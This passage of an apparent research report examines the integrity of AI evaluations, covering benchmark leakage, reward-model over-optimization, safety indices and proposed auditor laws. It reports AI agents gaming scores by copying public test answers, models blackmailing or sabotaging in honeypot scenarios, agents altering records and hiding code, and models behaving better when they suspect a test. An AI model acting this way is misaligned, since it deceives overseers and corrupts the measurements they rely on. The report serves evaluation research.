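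In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported an even clearer case. The researchers gave benchmark questions to four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots, and let them keep writing after they answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of these were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, including a typo in the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

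The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2, the highest of the four, to 68.6, the lowest. This adjustment is too harsh, since ERNIE could probably have answered many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, it recited 80.1% of the questions and its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. This implies that it got about 86% of the remaining questions right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the corresponding figures are 97% and 99%. Training on the recited questions may therefore have inflated ERNIE's scores much less than the adjusted ranking suggests. But ERNIE may also have trained on questions that it didn't recite, so its real ability is unknown.

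Memorization can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 81% and the tiny model 74%. With so few questions, that gap could be chance, but the tiny model's perfect score was clearly misleading.

### Practicing the format

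A model can also gain points without having seen any of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. Models trained after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions from other sources, the lead shrank to half a point on each test.

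The older models gained far more from this practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty. To check this, the researchers gave copies of the older models some practice. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did.

The newer models had learned, in part, how to take a multiple-choice exam. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and on these the newer models did no better than older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the possible answers and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better. Memorizing the questions probably doesn't explain the difference, because it should have helped in both formats.

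Such practice isn't necessarily gaming. Training on 600,000 math problems presumably makes a model better at math, which customers may want, whereas skill at picking a lettered answer is useful mainly on exams. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This would be a problem for safety tests, because an evaluator that first trained every model to refuse harmful requests would no longer be measuring how safe the released models are.

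### How quickly new tests wear out

The obvious remedy for a leaked test is to write a new one. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three frontier models could guess missing parts of older benchmarks much more often than missing parts of newly generated problems. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that even a recently published test can be contaminated, because its content may already exist elsewhere in another form. Developers can't reliably filter out such content because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, paraphrased questions get past filters that search the training data for matching text.

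New tests also have mistakes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

VentureBeat reported that scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that was new in May 2026, spanned 70 percentage points, compared with 30 for the same models on SWE-Bench Pro. It also reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. Contamination of the older benchmark may explain part of that fall, but the new tasks may simply have been harder.

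By November, DeepSWE was the familiar test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two newer models' scores on 89 of its tasks with their scores on altered versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. As in the ImageNet comparison, the scores may have dropped partly because the altered tasks were harder. Kimi scored higher than DeepSeek on both versions.

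The same researchers found more specific signs of leakage by checking whether models knew rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges used by the hidden test. While solving tasks normally, it stated such rules in 9 of 63 cases, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The model could have guessed the vocal ranges, since they are standard, and an AI judge counted the cases, so the counts may contain errors. However, an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule even after they changed the task to contradict it, which guessing doesn't easily explain.

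Most of these studies concern tests of ability, where developers want high scores. On tests of dangerous abilities, developers usually want low scores. If the answers to a hacking test leak into the training data, the model will look more dangerous than it is, so the developer has a strong reason to find and fix the leak. The developer has much less reason to look for leaks in a test of refusals, because they would make the model look safer.

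### Agents told to raise a score

AI agents can game a test even when nobody has asked them to cheat. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices. After each of up to 30 rounds of work, a simulated user reported the agent's score on a public test and asked for a higher one. The answers to the public test were in the agent's files. The researchers also scored each program on a private test that the agent couldn't see.

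In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent exploited the public answers, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% accuracy on the public test in all ten runs but stayed near 81% on the private test.

Agents that did better on the private tests also exploited the public tests more often, with a correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Llama 3.3 70B never exploited the public tests, but it may have lacked the skill to find a way to do so.

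When the user pushed harder, agents first exploited the test after about 4 rounds on average instead of 20. Explicitly telling them not to exploit it cut the share of runs in which they did so from 100% to 8.3%. If a manager at an AI company asks agents for a higher benchmark score and looks only at that score, the agents could game the benchmark without being told to, though a private test would expose this.

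### Several graders at once

The closest experiments to having several evaluators use reward models. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. At first the answers improve. If training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while quality falls, because the chatbot has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law. To measure it cheaply, they usually use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment.

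An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. It can use their mean, their lowest score (the worst case), or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score is like requiring a good result from every evaluator. Suppose three reward models each give an honest answer 6 points and give a misleading one 4, 4 and 13. The misleading answer scores higher on the mean, 7 to 6, but lower on the worst case, 4 to 6. It also scores lower, 5.2 to 6, with a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, which is 18 for the misleading answer and zero for the honest one. But if all three reward models make the same error and give the misleading answer 13, it scores higher under every rule.

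*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the mean, the worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty. In one set of experiments, the researchers generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This is similar to training several candidate models and releasing the one that tests best, though the experiments used far more candidates than a developer would. The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimization completely. The mean failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

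Reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot itself changes in response to its scores, was harder to control. The worst-case rule and the penalty reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a second, small penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which limited how hard the chatbot could optimize. Evaluators could limit developers' optimization in a similar way by capping how many versions of a model a developer may submit.

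*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports less optimistic results. It compared reward-model ensembles whose members differed only in the random choices made during their final training with ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the second kind did better. Neither eliminated over-optimization, because all the members made similar errors and the chatbot learned to exploit them.

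The variance formula for correlated errors predicts this pattern. For instance, if every reward model slightly overrates long answers, even the lowest score is too high.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three scoring layers on top performed about as well as three separate reward models, so engineers can use one model instead of three. The result may also mean that the separate models weren't much more independent of one another than the three scoring layers were.

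Later work, as summarized in *UMM-RM* (2025), has mostly looked for more efficient or more robust ways to combine reward models, although some stresses the value of diverse reward signals. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, which would compare a model trained against different kinds of graders, such as an AI judge, a human expert and an automatic record of an agent's actions, with a model trained against three AI judges.

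The existing experiments therefore probably underestimate how well evaluators that use different methods would work. Their poor results are a better guide to what happens when several benchmarks share an AI judge.

### Training on safety tests

A developer whose model fails a safety test can train it on similar scenarios. Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) and then checked whether the improvement carried over to other situations. The researchers used fictional scenarios called honeypots, in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

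The researchers generated new scenarios much like those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training data of this kind, the rate fell to about 1%.

They got a similar result from a very different set of examples, in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself is never tempted. This set was only one twenty-eighth the size of the largest honeypot set. The resulting model also scored best overall on an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehavior on such held-out measures.

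The quality of the reasoning in the training examples seems to have mattered most, and examples that merely differed from the test did little. As one step in producing the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

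Other kinds of indirect training also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises. The model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Varied training seems to make good behavior depend less on details of the setting. Even trivial details can matter. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

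Anthropic also trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on the test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Still, the near-zero score made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

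One company designed both the training and the tests behind these results, and it mainly used its small and medium-sized models. The broader assessment also covers a limited set of situations. In later work with new simulated workplaces, Anthropic found further failures, including an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change.

### When a model recognizes the test

Sonnet 4 can't have memorized the blackmail scenario, because its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario. But a model can suspect that it is being tested without having seen that particular test. That suspicion complicates any comparison of a model before and after safety training, including the anti-scheming training that OpenAI and Apollo Research tried in 2025.

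An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 2% of the time when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, the measured rate is 11%. If training then makes it recognize 90% of them and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls by about two-thirds, to 3.8%, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

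The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two causes of such suspicion. The first is the task itself, which may seem suspicious because few models have yet had to handle anything so dramatic. This doesn't necessarily spoil the test, because the same task would seem just as suspicious in real use. The second is the test environment, such as an oddly empty computer system, which is a worse problem because that clue will be absent in real use. To tell the two apart, the institute collected records of models doing similar tasks in real use and compared them with its tests.

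If several evaluators use similar simulated offices, a model that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize the others, and their results will agree because of that recognition rather than because of how the model normally behaves. An evaluator that adapts records of real work would add more information than another one that writes fictional emails.

### Varied tests and unstable rankings

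Using very different tests makes it harder for one trick to work on all of them, but it also makes an overall ranking less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote on the models.

Some benchmarks combine rankings by counting how often each model beats the others. In Zhang and Hardt's example, models A, B and C compete on nine tasks. A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Then a fourth model, D, enters. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats it on six, so B now leads A by 19 to 16, even though neither A nor B has changed. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that no reasonable way of combining rankings can always prevent a new model from changing the order of the existing ones.

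Averaging scores has a different weakness, because errors in one test's answer key can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90 and 50 on two yes-or-no tests, while B scores 70 and 65. A has the higher average, 70 to 67.5. Now replace half of the first test's answer key with coin flips. A's expected score on that test falls to 70 and B's to 60, so A still scores higher on it. But B now has the higher average, 62.5 to 60, because the first test separates the models less and so has less effect on which average is higher. This could not happen if A scored higher on both tests.

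Zhang and Hardt looked for this effect in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more the overall ranking could shift after changes that should have been irrelevant. Every benchmark showed this trade-off. However, they measured instability as the largest shift they could produce by searching for harmful changes, so accidental changes would usually do less damage.

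None of these tested dangerous behavior in AI agents, but the problem is probably severe for benchmarks that do. Zhang and Hardt measure disagreement as one minus Kendall's W. On that scale, the four agent-safety tests that Li and colleagues compared would score 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. An overall ranking based on them could depend heavily on which models were included or how the scores were scaled. Capability benchmarks are easier to combine because they agree more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that a single common factor explained 67% of the variation in results across benchmarks for AI agents.

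This is consistent with the economic argument for averaging, which assumes every score is a biased measure of the same thing. Tests for fraud, bias and bioweapons measure different things, so a ranking by their average depends on how much each test counts. A separate pass mark for each test avoids this problem, because whether a model passes one test doesn't depend on rival models' scores or on the scale of another test.

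### How companies differ from training runs

A model in training can't choose its graders, because the experimenters decide how many reward models to use, how to combine them and when to stop. A company, by contrast, can decline to be tested, publish only some of its results or argue that a test is bad, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about evaluator shopping, and they provide no evidence about catering because reward models don't have clients they could lose.

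These experiments also leave out the trade-offs a company faces. Training reinforces any trick that raises the score, however small the gain, but a company may decide that a higher score isn't worth the risk of a scandal, or that real safety work is too expensive even though it would raise the score. None of the experiments varies the fines, sales or reputation at stake, so they can't show how many evaluators it would take to change a company's decision.

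Companies can also use test results to change their training methods, which a training run can't do. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic found from held-out tests it ran on its own models that training on test-like scenarios didn't generalize, and it didn't use those scenarios for later models. Another developer with the same results could have kept the near-zero blackmail rate and published it, and the machine-learning experiments don't show which choice a company would make.

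## What AI developers have done under several evaluators

According to the public record, AI developers have reported results selectively, tuned models for one test and made real changes. In other cases, bad results made no visible difference. The best-documented case of selective reporting involves a leaderboard that measures popularity instead of safety.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

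Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were testing unreleased models there under disguised names. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. Arena published a score only for the variant a company released, so a company could try many and release the one that scored best.

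The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but about 50 from testing 20. These estimates are inconsistent, because by the best-of-N formula the first implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

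Arena's estimate accounts only for luck. The highest of 50 noisy scores is probably an overestimate, and later votes correct it. To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Arena objects, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a company that could discard the lower-scoring copy would still start four places higher.

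Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Later votes wouldn't erase that gap if people really preferred the second version. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, which is reasonable if the model voters like best is also the most useful. However, Meta customized its Llama 4 entry to please voters, and the version people could download was different. This is close to gaming, because most users never got the model that earned the score. Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

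Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's conversations helps. When they raised Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on Arena's own leaderboard could be smaller.

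Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. Arena says any company could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Willison thinks Arena's first reply avoided the main problem, that companies can discard low scores without anyone seeing them. Arena later promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once.

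Singh and colleagues could find the hidden variants because Arena shows them to the public. If a developer tests 27 versions of a model on a safety benchmark on its own computers and keeps the best one, outsiders cannot tell how many it tested.

### Changing the conditions of a test

Developers also decide how to run the benchmarks they report. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed a planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning back on and averaged the scores from 25 attempts, then returned to five attempts for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks and four attempts for o3-mini, while Google averaged the scores from 10 attempts for Gemini 3.

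A model that scores 80% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on all 500, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23. That difference could change the order of close competitors. But these changes are weak evidence that anyone chose a setup to get a higher score. Averaging more attempts makes a score more precise without raising it on average, and removing a tool would normally lower it. Developers may have made some changes for convenience because launch schedules are tight. Companies don't usually publish the setups they tried and rejected, so readers can't tell whether they chose a setup for convenience or for its score.

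Reports on safety tests leave out similar information. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every audit report should disclose:

- who the auditors were
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were selected and paid
- who reviewed their work

They compared this list with 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. Seven reports specified the auditors' access and resources. Only three had any information on selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and even those mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. No report specified when its results would go out of date, for instance after further training.

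Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a report with a low score could still describe excellent tests. But a reader who doesn't know how a developer picked its auditor can't judge whether the developer looked for a lenient one.

### Who moved in the safety index

Company-level indices give developers less control over what gets published. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index put Anthropic first with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index's main table shows OpenAI falling from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, though the text still calls the grade a C+. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the average opinion of at most seven reviewers isn't that precise.

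Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Fortune (2025) reported that every company from fourth place down had received a D or D− in the previous edition, so a small change in score could have moved a company several places. But the reviewers also described real differences. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and done more internal and external testing, and after a change of leadership it had begun to engage with the risks of advanced AI. The reviewers criticized xAI for gaps in its testing and for reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

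Two other changes make xAI's fall harder to interpret. The index added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and xAI failed to return the institute's questionnaire for the first time since the first edition. Its lower score reflects some combination of worse conduct, stricter criteria and less disclosure.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in risk assessment, but OpenAI led because it had a wider range of tests and a variety of outside testers. Rewarding outside testing is sensible, but it lets a developer raise its grade from one evaluator by hiring others. If the index credits the number of testers without checking how strict they are, the easiest way to raise a grade is to hire lenient ones.

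The index's reviewers wanted each company to report an independent review of its safety evaluations and to run a human uplift trial on the model the index examined. No company did either. An uplift trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. Both indicators had been in the previous edition, so companies knew about them. Anthropic had run uplift trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, perhaps because it considered the earlier results good enough. These trials are slow and expensive, so it isn't surprising that an index alone couldn't persuade companies to run them.

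The weakened pledges to pause are a clearer case of companies moving away from what evaluators wanted. Anthropic replaced its most important promise, to pause on its own, with a commitment to consider pausing depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers objected strongly, but Anthropic still got the best safety framework grade in the index, a B−, and kept its overall C+.

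Some good grades were also based on documents that didn't match a company's conduct. Reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but noted that the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. This is plausible, given how managers in other industries use ratings, but Tegmark has an interest in saying so. Mistral, which came last, argued that the index penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

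### What companies disclosed when someone asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

The rise in 2024 followed a change in how the researchers gathered information. They had previously collected public information themselves, but now they asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. All eight developers covered in both years scored higher, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to new disclosures, which covered an average of about 17 questions per company.

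The purpose of a transparency index is disclosure, so a company that reveals how much computing power it used has really improved, whereas a manufacturer that sends an ESG rater a new policy document may have factories as dirty as before. Some of the gains were less valuable, because the old criteria could give a point for a description of a model's abilities that was too vague to be useful. Some were also temporary. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

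For the 2025 edition, the researchers wrote 55 new questions, revised 36 and left nine unchanged. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. Stanford University (2025) said that individual companies had become significantly less transparent, with Meta's score falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

The fall in the average is poor evidence for that. Four companies were new to the index, and all scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The questions had also become stricter, though IBM still scored 95.

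Differences between companies are more informative, because they all faced the same new questions. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Failing to submit a report can't explain this pattern, because Anthropic didn't submit one and Meta did. Meta and Mistral probably became less open relative to their competitors, although the new questions may have suited some companies better than others.

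Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek a high one. This would be a mild form of lowest-common-denominator compliance, with bad publicity as the only penalty. But these companies have similar trade secrets and face similar lawsuits over their training data, which would lead them to withhold the same information even if they ignored the index.

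### How far the indices agree

In 2025, SaferAI's ratings of risk-management plans gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These are the only five companies that appear in all three sets of ratings, and the table shows how each would order them:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
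|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The three rankings from 2025 have a Kendall's W of 0.82. Unrelated rankings of five companies would agree this well less than 5% of the time. The four agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared had a W of 0.1 to 0.2. The indices agree about companies much more than those benchmarks agree about models, so a company gains less by choosing which index to quote than by choosing which benchmark to quote.

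This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because all three evaluators rely heavily on what companies publish. For one of its six categories, the Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers assign the grades. A company that publishes thorough documents will do well in all three evaluations, whether or not its models behave better.

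The evaluators disagree mostly because their assessments differ in scope. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored poorly despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. An index that gives more credit for research would rank Google higher. The largest disagreement was about xAI, which in December 2025 ranked fourth of eight companies in one index and tied for last of 13 in the other.

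SaferAI also lowered its ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind between October 2024 and 2025. The lower ratings and the weakened pledges suggest that some leading companies' published commitments have been getting weaker even as more evaluators grade them.

### More outside testers, but few public disagreements

Outside testing before release has become much more common. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the index AI Lab Watch, reported in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023. The only recent case of early access Stein-Perlman found was Google DeepMind sharing a model with the UK institute, whose testers couldn't get a version without safety training.

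By mid-2026, four developers named outside testers for their main models, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and Meta gave testers versions without safety training, and Google DeepMind turned off its safety filters. That is real progress in testing, though it doesn't show that the models themselves became safer. The number of testers also says little about how well a company assesses risk:

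| Model | Named outside testers | Company's grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | D+ |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |

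Meta named the most testers and got the lowest grade of the four. Outside testing is only part of that grade, and a company with a weak reputation may hire more testers to improve its reputation.

The institute's summaries of these companies' documents don't mention any case in which outside testers disagreed about a model, partly because the testers mostly examined different risks. The main overlap was in cybersecurity, where Irregular and both government institutes tested GPT-5.5. Disagreements may also stay private, since developers decide what goes into their own documents and some government findings remain confidential. Published agreement therefore doesn't establish that the original results agreed, as is also true of credit ratings for complex securities.

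OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, while Apollo Research found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming. These findings are compatible, because a model can misbehave more often in small ways without becoming more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI published its own result even though it was less favorable than Apollo's.

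Tests can prevent less when they finish late. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after staff were already using the model widely, whereas Meta's finished before broad internal use. Some bad results also had no visible effect. xAI released Grok 4.1 although it reported that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. Its published assessment set no limit for either trait.

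### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes.

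Neither company declared itself the winner, though each had a commercial reason to. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about the results on false answers, since one that counts only mistakes would prefer Claude, while one that also penalizes unnecessary refusals might not. It's unclear whether either company changed a model because of the exercise.

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring of AI agents in 2026 after outside researchers reviewed it. This is one of the clearer cases of a developer fixing something an evaluator had criticized.

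### Why this record can't isolate the effect of disagreement

The safety index covers nine companies, so a correlation between their grades and how much their evaluators disagreed would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. There is also no comparison group, because the leading developers all face much the same benchmarks, indices and government institutes. They differ mainly in which outside testers they use, and they largely choose those testers themselves.

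Other factors changed at the same time. Several companies updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the indices may have had little to do with those updates. Families sued AI companies over users' suicides, and Meta changed its leadership. The evaluators also changed their criteria between editions, so changes in a company's standing are partly due to the new criteria.

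Even a clear benefit from outside testing wouldn't show that disagreement among evaluators matters, because one good tester might have had the same effect as several that disagree. A single case also establishes little. After receiving sharply different rankings in December 2025, xAI stopped answering the safety index's questionnaire and fell three places. The conflicting ratings may have convinced its managers that the grades weren't worth the effort, or the managers may have lost interest in safety for reasons unrelated to any index.

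An index could get better evidence by randomly choosing a few of its indicators to count double in the next edition and announcing them in advance. Any extra improvement on those indicators, compared with the others, would show how strongly companies respond to what an evaluator rewards. Researchers could then check whether the response was weaker for companies that other evaluators had rated very differently, although with nine companies that comparison would be rough.

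## Who will choose the auditors: laws and proposals

AI developers mostly choose their own outside testers, and nearly every rule that governments have adopted or proposed would leave that choice with them. The rules differ more in who sets the standard and how much the public can read. Several rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers.

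| Rule and status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Is one evaluator enough? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | The company | The company | The company | Yes | A roadmap for safety controls |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | Yes | A summary and a redacted report |
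| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Congress sets the goal, and the IVO proposes methods for federal approval | Yes, unless officials order another assessment | A summary and a redacted report |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted, voluntary) | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | The company | The state | Yes | A certification |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | The developer, from accredited organizations | The developer | The accredited organization | Yes | A certification |
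| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer | Not specified | The developer, within general criteria | Yes, and some models need none | A summary, if needed to address the risk |

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, staff with the power to act on problems, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce these promises.

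By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. It then has until January 31, 2027, to set minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it sets the standards that the auditor will presumably check, which gives the two time to negotiate what the company must do to pass.

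The scope may be narrow too. According to The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." An auditor could check this thoroughly without testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Under these terms, outsiders will know whether a company has hired an auditor but not how strict the auditor is. Desai wants the companies to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors and to publish the scope and limits of each assessment, which would make auditors easier to compare.

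### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to undergo outside review. The House sent it to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of its sponsors had hoped for a committee vote that month. By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. It is still the most detailed American plan for choosing auditors, and lawmakers may well copy it in later bills.

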